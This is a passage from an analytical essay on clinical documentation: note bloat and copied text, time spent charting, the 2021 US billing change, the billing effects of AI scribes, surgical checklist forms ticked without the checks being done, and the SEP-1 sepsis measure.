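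Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of the amounts of repeated and new text. Repeated text grew from about 190 words per note to about 380, while new text grew only from about 210 to 265, so roughly three-quarters of the growth was repetition. Clinicians call this *note bloat*, the lengthening of notes with text that repeats earlier notes or doesn't help with care.

In 2018, note writers typed an average of 29% of each clinical note and copied 15% from elsewhere. Templates supplied the other 56%. A template can insert a patient's whole medication list, or the text of a complete normal examination, in a moment.

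Notes for visits billed at level 4 were about 28% longer than notes for level 3 visits, after adjusting for several other factors. Doctors may have written more to charge more, but a complicated patient also justifies a higher charge and takes more words to describe. And because insurers had paid by the item since 1995, the payment rules alone don't explain why notes kept growing after 2009. Text had become easier to add, which may explain more of the growth. Notes were 1.8% longer for each year later that their author had joined the hospital, so someone who started in 2018 would write about 26% more than a similar colleague who started in 2005. Rule and colleagues don't know why. Trainees also wrote notes 26% longer than other authors, although trainees have less to gain from the bill.

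Billing might also lead doctors to copy text so they could charge for work they hadn't done. US officials warned hospitals about this in a letter, and *Following the money* (Zhang, Shubina and colleagues, 2013) tested one version of the worry. Under the rules of the time, doctors could charge more for a visit if the note recorded its length and showed that more than half of it was spent on counselling. The researchers examined 155,168 visits by patients with diabetes to doctors affiliated with two Boston hospitals. They counted advice on diet, exercise or weight as copied if the sentence was identical to one in the same doctor's previous note.

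Notes with copied advice and a recorded time tended to have lower charges, the opposite of what we would expect if doctors were copying advice to inflate their bills. The odds of a higher charge were 70.5% lower than for notes with freshly written advice and a recorded time, and 46% lower than for notes with no advice. The researchers think the doctors copied both the advice and the time from an old note, then charged for what they had actually done.

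The study is good evidence against one kind of abuse, but it has limits. Only about 2% of the notes recorded time spent on counselling. Among the rest, notes with copied advice had slightly higher charges than notes with no advice, possibly because doctors copy more when patients have long histories. The hospitals also audited every doctor's billing each year, which may have discouraged cheating. The study didn't test whether doctors copied lists of symptoms and examinations to reach a higher count, the practice that the bullet points rewarded most directly.

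### Errors in copied text

Copying can introduce errors into a record even when nobody means to deceive. Lee and colleagues watched a resident (a doctor in training) discover that a note still listed a feeding tube that staff had already removed. The resident had copied the previous day's note and found it tedious to check every line. One senior surgeon argued that if people edited every note properly, they would spend far more time at the computer than with patients.

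Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, measured errors in copied text in an intensive care unit's notes. Between 2017 and 2022, residents' notes there grew by 21%, and the copied share rose from 42% to 56%. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes from a random 2022 sample with laboratory results, drug records and signed orders. The reviewer found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes.

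That figure doesn't show that copying causes more errors than typing, because the reviewer checked only the copied text. Also, 61% of the errors were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan didn't mention. The reviewer masked all typed and templated text, so a drug that the resident had typed on another line might have counted as missing.

The study's best evidence against copying is that notes with a larger copied share had more outdated statements. The correlation was weak (0.22), and outdated statements made up only 11% of the errors. Omissions and other false statements did not vary with the copied share.

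Attending physicians, the senior doctors on the unit, wrote much shorter notes than residents, and the share they copied hardly changed over the same years. Residents do most of the documentation, so the difference may just reflect who has to write the long note.

### How long clinicians spend on records

Estimates of the time clinicians spend on records vary widely, partly because researchers define the task differently. Record systems can log doctors' keystrokes and mouse movements. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* found that US doctors in outpatient clinics spent 5.8 hours in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. They spent 2.3 of those hours on documentation and the rest on tasks such as reading charts and ordering tests. About 42% of the total record time fell outside clinic hours or on days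 without appointments, so doctors do much of this work in their own time.

The figures for nurses range more widely. *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* cites a Welsh study in which observers timed nurses and found that documentation took up 10.6% of their work. But that study counted some writing under other headings, including handover and clerical work. *Registered Nurses’ Perspectives on Documenting Social Determinants of Health* cites a large American study that found a share of about 19%, whether or not the hospital used electronic records. This suggests that what a hospital asks nurses to record matters more than whether they record it on paper. The same article cites an average of 5.43 hours of documentation per shift in three Saudi hospitals.

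In *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record*, nurses' guesses at how much of a shift they spent on documentation ranged from 10% to 50%, and many thought the amount was appropriate. In the system's log, the grids where they enter vital signs and assessments accounted for 31%, which would be nearly four hours of a twelve-hour shift.

None of these figures separates defensive charting from other charting. A nurse takes the same few seconds to record a blood pressure whether a colleague needs it or it would matter only in a lawsuit. An hour saved on records would also not necessarily go to patients. Recent studies in acute hospitals found that nurses spend only 27% to 32% of their time on direct care, so many other tasks could absorb the hour.

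### What happened when the counting stopped

On 1 January 2021, Medicare, the US federal insurance program mainly for older people, stopped using counts of history and examination items to set the billing level of an outpatient visit. Doctors could instead choose the level by time spent or by the complexity of their decisions. Emergency departments followed in 2023. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* describes the aims as less administrative work, shorter notes and fewer audits.

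If doctors had been writing long notes mainly to collect bullet points, notes should have become shorter after 2021. Apathy, Hare, Fendrich and Cross tested this with data on more than 300,000 US clinicians, and one of them described the results for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Billing changed at once. The share of dermatologists' visits billed at level 4, for example, rose from 22% to 34%. But notes stayed the same length, and clinicians spent as much time writing them as before.

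The study covered only the first few months, and habits might take longer to change. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, followed 18,392 physicians on a different record system to the end of 2021. Compared with a year earlier, documentation time had fallen by 7 to 16 seconds per visit, depending on the specialty, less than the 19 seconds Medicare had predicted. Documentation time was already falling slightly before the change, so the new rules may not explain the whole drop.

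*Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to April 2023. The researchers work for Epic, the leading US seller of electronic records, and examined 1.7 billion notes. Since May 2020, the average note had grown by 8.1%, while the average time spent writing it had fallen by 11.1%, from 5.4 minutes to 4.8. About 40% of clinicians had shortened their notes. Organizations whose notes became shorter had also cut back on copying and on tools that insert text from elsewhere in the chart.

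A note's length is a poor measure of the time it takes from patients. The Epic figures suggest that writers were spending less effort on longer notes, which leaves more work for their readers.

Doctors perceived a larger change than the logs recorded. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 87 primary care doctors at a San Francisco medical centre about the new rules. Of these, 84% said they now put less time and effort into the list of symptoms, and 41% said the same of the history and examination. On a scale from 1 (writing mainly for billing) to 10 (writing mostly what matters for care), the average rose from 5.7 to 6.3 among the 56 doctors who answered both before and after the change. Yet logged time per visit fell by only about a minute from over 31 minutes, and the doctors who reported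 saving effort were not the ones whose logged time had fallen.

One explanation is that these doctors wrote about as much as before but wrote more useful things. That would benefit patients but wouldn't show up in counts of words and minutes. However, the doctors were judging their own notes, after their employer had trained them in the new rules. The American Medical Association, which had helped to revise the rules, funded the study and employed some of its authors.

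Notes may have stayed long for several reasons. The new rules didn't address lawsuits, so doctors still feared leaving something out. They also still had to describe how complex a case was to justify a higher charge. And the surgeons whom Lee and colleagues interviewed in 2024 and 2025 were still using templates built around the old counts.

In April 2021, three months after the new billing rules, federal law began requiring US clinicians to let patients read their notes without delay or charge. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?* compared cancer doctors' notes from before and after patients gained access. Follow-up notes grew by about 500 characters, or roughly five sentences, while first-visit notes and letters did not change. If other doctors also began explaining more to patients, some of the growth after 2021 may have been useful, and that growth could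 have hidden a reduction in text written for insurers.

### AI scribes

Since about 2023, many US clinics have adopted AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note. Scribes could reduce the conflict between talking and charting, because a doctor who uses one can spend the whole visit talking and still leave a detailed record. This is close to the version of the worked example where documentation takes little effort.

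The evidence on time mostly supports this. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a 2025 review of six studies, found that doctors consistently spent less time on documentation. In one study it fell from 90 minutes a day to 70. Some of the studies also found longer notes, by 30 to 50 words in one and 542 characters in another. But *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a 2026 study of 100 clinicians, found that notes were 690 characters shorter with a scribe, after adjusting for factors such as how ill the patient was. Clinicians spent 73 seconds less on documentation per patient during the shift and 9 seconds more afterwards. The effect on note length may depend on how much templated text the scribe replaces.

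There is less evidence on quality. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments, one written by a clinician and one by AI. The AI notes scored higher overall, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, mostly because they were better organized and more thorough. They scored slightly lower for accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. With so few notes, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

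The dispute over scribes is mainly about money. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, at one health system in San Francisco. Each week, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units, the points that US insurers use to price medical services. At Medicare's rates, that is worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. Insurers didn't reject more of their claims.

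Doctors who adopted scribes also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so part of their extra income came from extra visits. The increase per visit was only 0.04 units. It might reflect more care, a fuller record of the same care, or exaggeration, and the study couldn't distinguish between them. Doctors chose whether to use a scribe, although adopters and non-adopters had followed similar trends beforehand.

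Larger figures come from sources with more at stake. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, report that billing units at one Virginia health system rose by 11% and documented diagnoses that affect insurance payments rose by 14%. The company that sells the system its scribe published those numbers. Trilliant Health, in *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, found a shift toward higher-level visits at six large systems that use scribes, and considers fuller documentation the likely reason. But it compared 2018 with 2024, and the 2021 rules raised billing levels during that period independently of AI.

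Dai and colleagues point out that higher charges don't prove exaggeration, because busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions that they did consider. A scribe that records these conditions makes the chart more accurate and may also raise the bill under US payment rules.

Insurers have begun to respond. In October 2025, Cigna started paying many level 4 and 5 claims at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher charge. This is another penalty for unclear documentation, and it gives doctors a reason to buy software that writes clearer justifications. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, many clinicians valued scribes less for speed than for completeness and for supplying the language that payment and compliance rules require. The American Hospital Association objects in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that some insurers cut payments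 automatically, without reading the notes. If so, a more careful note would help the doctor only on appeal.

Each side has a financial interest in its account, and better data are still scarce. According to Axios' *Future of Health Care* in April 2026, a working group of insurers and providers agreed that billing levels had risen, particularly in 2025, but had no good figures for that year. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, says only that scribes could increase spending if they capture more diagnoses and services.

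Scribes also create a new way to check the record. Dai and colleagues suggest that health systems compare a random sample of signed notes with the audio of the visits. A reviewer could then hear whether the doctor asked about a symptom instead of inferring it from a stock sentence. This would cost much less than the shadowing Berdahl's team carried out. However, the audio wouldn't reveal an examination done in silence, and patients might speak less freely if they knew someone could listen later.

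### What records do for patients

Patients depend on records when the person treating them wasn't there the day before. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Nurses and Nursing Care*, a 2026 review of research in low- and middle-income countries, cites studies in which electronic records made nurses' notes easier to read and patient information more complete and easier to find. Several also found that nurses saved time. Rule and colleagues are concerned about bloat, but they credit the move from paper to electronic records with safer prescribing and closer adherence to treatment guidelines.

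It is harder to establish whether time spent charting makes care worse. In the emergency department study of AI scribes, clinicians wrote longer notes and spent more time in the record for sicker patients. A simple comparison would therefore show worse outcomes where staff charted more, even if the charting did no harm. Rule and colleagues didn't link note length to patients' health, and they say that doing so would take an experiment. The studies of the 2021 billing change measured time, note length, charges and opinions, but not patient outcomes.

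The evidence closest to patient harm concerns duplicated text rather than time spent on notes. Grattan and colleagues cite studies that associate heavy duplication with more readmissions and more hospital-acquired infections. They also cite evidence that banning copy-paste reduced readmissions, although the bans stopped copying only briefly.

An earlier study of diabetes care suggests how copied records and poor care might go together. Zhang and colleagues found that patients' blood sugar improved more when their doctors wrote new notes of lifestyle advice, but not when the notes repeated old advice word for word. The most likely reason is that some of the copied sentences described conversations that hadn't taken place at that visit. Copying a sentence takes almost no time, so charting can't have crowded out those conversations. But because of the copied text, anyone who relied on the chart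 wouldn't have known they were missing.

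## The surgical safety checklist and the form that records it

Many hospitals require surgical teams to go through a safety checklist aloud during each operation, and a nurse then records that they did so. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the best-known version in 2008. The patient benefits only from what the team says and does, but a hospital that reports its compliance to a government measures it by counting the records.

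### Three pauses in an operation

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) divides the original checklist's 19 items among three pauses.

The *sign-in* comes before the anaesthetic, while the patient can still correct mistakes. A nurse and an anaesthetist confirm who the patient is, which operation the patient has agreed to and where on the body it will be. They also ask about allergies, prepare for breathing problems or heavy bleeding, and check that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working.

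The *time-out* comes just before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role, and the team again confirms the patient, the site and the procedure. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each mention what might go wrong. The team also confirms that the patient has had, within the past hour, any antibiotics needed to help prevent infection, and that the right scans are on display.

The *sign-out*, or debrief, comes before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms aloud that the team has counted the needles, sponges and instruments, so that none is left inside the patient. The nurse also confirms that any tissue sample is labeled with the right name. The team then discusses equipment faults and the patient's recovery.

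The checklist is partly meant to make the team speak aloud, since a surgeon who expects heavy bleeding but doesn't mention it hasn't helped the anaesthetist prepare. But like the nurse's talk at the bedside, these conversations leave no record unless someone writes them down.

### Ticking the form in advance

*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) draws on 185 hours of observation of 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital, on-the-spot interviews with twelve nurses, and a survey of surgical teams. The researchers collected the data between 2017 and 2019, when Ontario hospitals had to report the percentage of operations in which teams used the checklist. The provincial health ministry linked this figure to funding decisions, but nobody audited it.

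The circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area around the patient, filled in a compliance form in the electronic record. Hospital policy and professional standards required the nurse to tick each box only after seeing the team complete that step, but nurses often ticked every box beforehand. One nurse, whom the researchers call Amelia, showed an observer a fully ticked form while the team was still putting the patient to sleep.

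Amelia said the team "always" ran the checklist. A box ticked before the time-out may turn out to be accurate, since a nurse who has seen a hundred time-outs can reasonably expect another. But the observers rarely saw a debrief, and the nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs". The debrief boxes were still always ticked on the forms the nurses showed the researchers.

Facey and colleagues studied one hospital and don't report how many of the 51 forms nurses filled in early, so their evidence is more useful for explaining why nurses did it than for estimating how often.

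### Why nurses ticked "yes"

The hospital aimed to have 100% of charts complete. A nurse who left a box blank could expect a visit from a manager, and Amelia mentioned not wanting "to get disciplined". A nurse could meet the goal by filling in the chart, even if the team did nothing differently.

Blank boxes also produced error reports, which went to the nurse who had finished the chart. A report could arrive three weeks after the operation, when the nurse was unlikely to remember whether the team had held a debrief. One nurse said that in this position "you'll always say 'yes'", because a surgeon, if asked, would reply that of course they had done it. In a long operation with several changes of staff, the nurse who received the report might not have been in the room for the step in question.

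The form discouraged an honest "no". It highlighted the "yes" fields in red. Nurses could tick "no", but most didn't see this as a realistic option. One wrote that they had to indicate "yes" to complete the chart, even when the team had skipped part of the checklist.

Nurses had little power to get the team to do a skipped step, which would have changed the answer on the form. Surgeons generally led the checklist, and observers never saw one stop during the 51 operations to make sure the nurse could keep track of it. Surgeons risked nothing by skipping the debrief, and staff described some surgeons as rude or hostile when questioned, so a nurse who insisted on it risked an argument.

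The layout of the record also gave nurses a more ordinary reason to tick the debrief box early. To confirm the debrief at the end of the case, they had to go back through the chart while staff were leaving and preparing for the next patient. Ticking the box earlier, while they were already on that page, saved time and meant that nobody would forget it.

The hospital was therefore penalizing unclear records without checking whether clear ones were true. In the earlier worked example, bluffing became attractive when filler passed for real work one time in ten. Here, a false tick passed almost every time. Falsifying a patient's record is professional misconduct, so the nurses did take a risk, though a remote one. One nurse said the hospital had tried to discipline colleagues for ticking early but failed because its own software didn't meet the nursing standards.

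This is false recording rather than substitution. Ticking a box takes a second, and nothing in the study suggests that nurses gave up patient care to do it. But the hospital lost information. Teams that skipped the debrief produced the same forms as teams that held one, so the ministry could learn nothing about debriefs from the percentage it received, and the hospital's managers couldn't use the forms to find the surgeons who left early. The error report listed a blank box as the nurse's failure to finish the chart, not as a possible sign that the team had missed a step.

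Facey and colleagues suggest putting each stage on its own page, so that nurses can record it when it happens. More drastically, they also suggest that hospitals no longer be required to chart or report checklist use.

### False ticks without a penalty

Removing the penalty might not stop false entries. Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013), in *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, compared two UK hospitals with one in sub-Saharan Africa. Nobody at the African hospital monitored the checklist, and a nurse there said skipping it had no consequences. Nurses still ticked boxes for steps nobody had taken. They always recorded the surgical site as marked, although the hospital had no surgical markers. One nurse recorded a tissue sample as correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient.

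Staff at this hospital had reason to fear blame if an operation went wrong, because they distrusted its management and the courts. Aveling and colleagues think this encouraged misleading records. A nurse may want a complete form as protection against blame even if no inspector asks for it, as with the defensive charting described earlier.

The UK hospitals audited checklist use and could discipline staff who refused to take part. Their teams used the checklist in every operation the researchers watched. However, some staff continued other tasks during the checks, and at least one surgeon left before the sign-out. The audits probably helped get the checklist used, but these hospitals also had better equipment and a longer history of safety checks.

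The African hospital provides some evidence that observation alone can change behaviour. Few teams used the checklist early in the researchers' two-week visit, but all of them did by the last two days. They didn't complete any more of the items, though, so the researchers' presence improved only the most visible part of compliance.

### Recorded and observed compliance

More than 90% of the Colorado hospitals that answered a survey said they had adopted the state's version of the checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, then arranged 854 observations at ten hospitals. Most of the observers were operating-room staff who had no part in the procedure, and they tried not to let the team know what they were doing.

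Teams confirmed the patient and the procedure in at least 95% of cases. They discussed expected blood loss in 19%, displayed essential scans in 36% and introduced themselves in 30%. At three hospitals, teams completed the checks before anaesthesia no more than 5% of the time.

The survey figure and the observations measure different things, since a hospital can truthfully say it has adopted a checklist that its teams use badly. Some omissions may also have been harmless, because colleagues who work together every day don't need to introduce themselves and blood loss is seldom a concern in a routine hernia repair. A British study of 294 operations at five hospitals, cited by Biffl and colleagues, offers a closer comparison. Administrative audits showed checklist use in 95% of cases, but observers found that teams had communicated all the information in only 55%.

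*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video and electronic records of the same 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. On average, the electronic records showed 89% of the checklist items as complete, but the videos showed that teams had spoken only 47% of them aloud at the right time. The gap varied greatly between items.

| Item | Spoken at the right time | Ticked in the record |
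|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 100% | 87% |
| Risk of inhaling stomach contents | 67% | 69% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 22% | 89% |
| Need for antibiotics | 11% | 69% |
| Team introductions | 7% | 96% |

These figures exaggerate how much work the teams skipped, because the researchers counted a silent check as not done. Staff did check the pulse oximeter, for example, but almost never mentioned it. They also counted the instruments aloud in every operation, though often too early for the count to qualify as part of the sign-out. But the video showed no sign-out in nine operations, and only three records lacked one, so at least six records included a sign-out that didn't happen.

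Matching totals can also be misleading. Teams discussed the risk of inhaling stomach contents about as often as nurses ticked the box for it, but the video and the record agreed in only 58% of operations. If the nurses had ticked the same number of boxes at random, the expected agreement would have been about 56%. The tick on a particular patient's chart was therefore almost no guide to whether the team had discussed the risk.

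Observers sometimes report higher compliance than the records show. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, collected records of 8,622 operations at twelve hospitals. On average, teams had used each section of the checklist in 91% of operations, counting a section as used if a single item was ticked. In the same programme, trained colleagues observed teams' use of checklist sections on 715 occasions and reported that the section was used in 98% of them (Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues, 2022, *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*).

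The teams may have tried harder because colleagues were watching, but the observers could also see how well the teams used the checklist. Everyone stopped work for it in only 61% of cases. At the time-out, the person leading the checklist nearly always read out the patient's identity, but someone checked it against another source, such as the wristband, in only 45% of cases.

The sign-out was the weakest stage in Switzerland too. For *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019) observed teams at a hospital in Basel. The teams confirmed nearly every item at the time-out but carried out only 7 of 32 sign-outs correctly. Usually a surgeon, nurse or anaesthetist had already left or was busy elsewhere, so teams have practical reasons to skip this stage however the hospital records it. The Canadian form hid the missing debriefs but probably didn't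 cause them.

### Fewer deaths in 2009, little change in 2014

Governments adopted the checklist largely because of the study by Haynes and colleagues. Eight hospitals in eight countries, four of them high-income, introduced the checklist in up to four operating rooms each. The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication from 11.0% to 7.0%.

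Ontario required hospitals to report checklist use from July 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months before and three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted it, a total of more than 215,000 procedures. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Complications hardly changed, at 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Hospitals meanwhile reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. (Nancy Baxter, one of the researchers, later worked on the study of early ticking as well.)

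The two results on deaths conflict less than they seem to. If the fall in Ontario was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths over three months. The Ontario data are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out a halving but not a worthwhile benefit. In the 2009 study, deaths at the four high-income hospitals fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also be due to chance.

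The disagreement over complications is harder to explain. Complications fell by almost a third at the high-income hospitals in 2009, while the Ontario data make a reduction of more than about 10% unlikely. Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which miss some complications, but if the records missed the same share before and after, a fall of a third should still have been visible.

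### Poor use, weak effect or study design

Many critics of the Ontario study blamed poor use of the checklist for its results. Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote the accompanying editorial, doubted the hospitals' compliance figures, The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A group that included someone who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada wrote in a critique for Longwoods, a health publisher, that the study might do patients a disservice. Other critics pointed out that Ontario didn't require formal team training.

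The gaps between recorded and observed checklist use make this explanation plausible, and Urbach and colleagues accept that it may be right. They also describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Patients with a complete checklist had 77% lower odds of dying than patients treated before the checklist was introduced.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. Patients whose team didn't complete the checklist had 57% higher odds of dying than patients treated before it existed. The missing checklist can't explain that increase, because the earlier patients had no checklist either. Teams probably skipped it in emergencies and with the sickest patients, which would also make the patients with complete checklists look unusually safe.

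Poor use of the checklist also wouldn't fully restore the case for a mandate. Ontario's approach followed WHO recommendations and resembled that of many other places. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. If teams used the checklist badly under those conditions, other governments that simply require it should expect something similar.

A second possibility is that the checklist has little effect in hospitals that already do most of what is on it. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied to their critics that North American hospitals had monitored oxygen during surgery for decades and that accreditors had long required staff to mark the surgical site.

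The 2009 data partly support this. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. A hospital that already gave antibiotics on time couldn't gain as much. But at one high-income hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. Either the conversations helped in ways nobody measured, or something other than the checklist caused the improvement.

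The design of the 2009 study doesn't rule out the latter. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, and the hospitals knew they were being studied, which can make people work more carefully. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a researcher was in the room, but that doesn't remove the effect of taking part in a prominent international project. Hospitals that see good results are also more likely to publish them. The Ontario study avoids that problem because it included nearly every hospital in the province.

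But it too was a before-and-after comparison, and it was short. Surgical results tend to improve over time anyway, which would make a checklist look better than it is, so the before-and-after design is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues wrote that no randomized trial had shown the checklist to be effective, and called for trials that assign whole hospitals at random. In 2025, Møller and colleagues considered the evidence of benefit clear, while acknowledging that some studies hadn't found it.

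On this evidence, the checklist seems unlikely to halve deaths in well-equipped hospitals. It is much harder to tell whether the checklist is less helpful than that or Ontario's teams used it badly. Reliable compliance figures would have let the researchers compare hospitals that used it properly with those that didn't, but almost every large community hospital reported 99% or 100% compliance. The researchers instead used each hospital's adoption date as a rough sign of enthusiasm, and found that early adopters did no better than late ones.

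## The United States sepsis measure

In the operating rooms, the forms recorded as done some steps that teams had skipped. The worry with the American measure of sepsis care is that staff do exactly what they record, but the recorded care does the patient little good. If it displaces better care, comparing the record with a video wouldn't reveal that.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The United States has more than 1.7 million cases and 350,000 deaths a year, according to *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025). Early sepsis can look like many other illnesses, so hospitals sometimes treat it late. In October 2015 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began requiring hospitals to report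 how often they followed a fixed set of steps called the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle, or SEP-1.

### What a hospital must do to pass

Timing starts once the chart shows three things within six hours of each other: a suspected infection, at least two general signs of illness such as a fever or a fast pulse, and a failing organ. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that must follow.

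| Deadline | Step | Which patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Measure lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen | All |
| 3 hours | Take blood cultures (samples in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria) before giving antibiotics | All |
| 3 hours | Give broad-spectrum antibiotics | All |
| 3 hours | Give 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight | Low blood pressure, or lactate of 4.0 mmol/L or more |
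| 6 hours | Measure lactate again | First lactate above 2.0 mmol/L |
| 6 hours | Give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure | Septic shock, if blood pressure stays low |
| 6 hours | Re-examine the patient's circulation and record it | Septic shock |

Septic shock is the most dangerous form of sepsis, in which blood pressure stays low despite fluids or the first lactate reading is very high. The fluid rule means 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient.

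Hospital staff review up to 20 sepsis cases a month. A case passes only if the patient received every step, so missing one step counts the same as missing them all. Staff can therefore stop reading a chart at the first missing step. A hospital's score is the percentage of cases that pass. The average was 49% in the first public data, from 2017 (Kempker, Kramer and colleagues, 2019, *State-level hospital compliance with and performance in the Centers for Medicaid*), and about 60% in 2023.

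Good care can fail SEP-1 if the chart doesn't document it properly. A sepsis coordinator told Birken, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Sepsis Diagnostic Excellence*, that most of the hospital's misses happened because the department was busy. A nurse might give the antibiotic on time but scan it five minutes later, after the deadline. A doctor may give less fluid than the rule requires if the chart states the reason, but *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation* warns that the reason must be precise enough to satisfy the chart reviewer. A doctor whose reason is sound but vaguely worded therefore gets the same result as one who forgot the fluid.

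*Evidence Underpinning the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' Severe Sepsis (2018)*, a systematic review, estimated that SEP-1 could require as many as 141 tasks and three hours of documentation for a single patient. That maximum applies to the 2015 version of the rules, which CMS revised in 2017. Hospitals report only a sample of cases, but clinicians can't know during treatment which ones will be sampled, so they have to document all of them with the same care.

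### More blood tests, no clear fall in deaths

Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, compared 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals in the two years before and the two years after SEP-1 began. They identified suspected sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and orders for blood cultures rather than from chart diagnoses. Hospitals that look harder for sepsis find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if treatment hasn't improved.

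| | Before SEP-1 | After SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 24 hours | 61.9% | 77.9% |
| Antibiotic against MRSA, a resistant bacterium, within 24 hours | 20.6% | 23.2% |
| Antibiotic against *Pseudomonas*, another hard-to-treat bacterium, within 24 hours | 30.1% | 39.8% |
| Died in hospital | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Discharged to a hospice | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| Died in hospital or went to a hospice | 20.3% | 20.4% |

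Lactate testing was already becoming more common, but the odds of a test jumped by about a third when the measure began. Antibiotic use kept rising along its earlier trend. A smaller share of patients died in hospital, but the share who left for end-of-life care grew by about as much, so a verifier who counted only hospital deaths would have seen an improvement.

Lactate testing is one of the easiest steps on the list for a hospital to increase. The hospital can add the test to a standard set of orders, and the laboratory records the time. But the result helps only if it changes the treatment. Rhee and colleagues (2021) cite a randomized trial in which patients whose treatment was guided by lactate were no more likely to survive than those whose doctors relied on bedside signs of blood flow. Hospitals did the extra tests and recorded them accurately, but there is little sign that those tests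 saved lives.

That does not show substitution. Drawing blood takes a few minutes, and nobody measured what staff would otherwise have done with the time. The extra tests may have been added to the usual care.

The finding on deaths is also less precise than the matching totals suggest. After adjustment for earlier trends and how ill the patients were, the data are consistent with anything from a 30% reduction in the odds of death or hospice discharge to a 29% increase. The study couldn't measure fluids, and it ended before CMS published hospitals' scores in July 2018.

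A second study, of 11 hospitals in one health system, had similar results. Ian Barbash and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh found a rise of 23.7 percentage points in lactate testing within three hours but no improvement in patients' outcomes, Physician's Weekly reported. By the end of 2017, the death rate was 4.0%, against 3.9% expected from the earlier trend, according to figures in Ford and colleagues. Neither study rules out a worthwhile benefit. In this one, the margin of error includes a death rate 0.9 points lower than expected, which would be nearly a quarter fewer deaths.

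### When hospitals ran short of culture bottles

SEP-1 requires a blood culture, and in July 2024 a shortage of culture bottles gave hospitals a reason to skip it. Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2026), in *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?*, studied two Nebraska hospitals that had advised doctors to save bottles for the patients who needed them most. The share of sepsis cases that passed SEP-1 fell from 51.1% to 41.1%. Cases that failed because of a late or missing culture rose from 12.3% to 26.8%.

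Two physicians reviewed all 16 cases from 2022 to 2024 in which nobody took a culture, most of them during the shortage. They judged that a positive result might have changed treatment in only two. Half of the patients had urinary infections, and a urine sample had already identified the bacteria.

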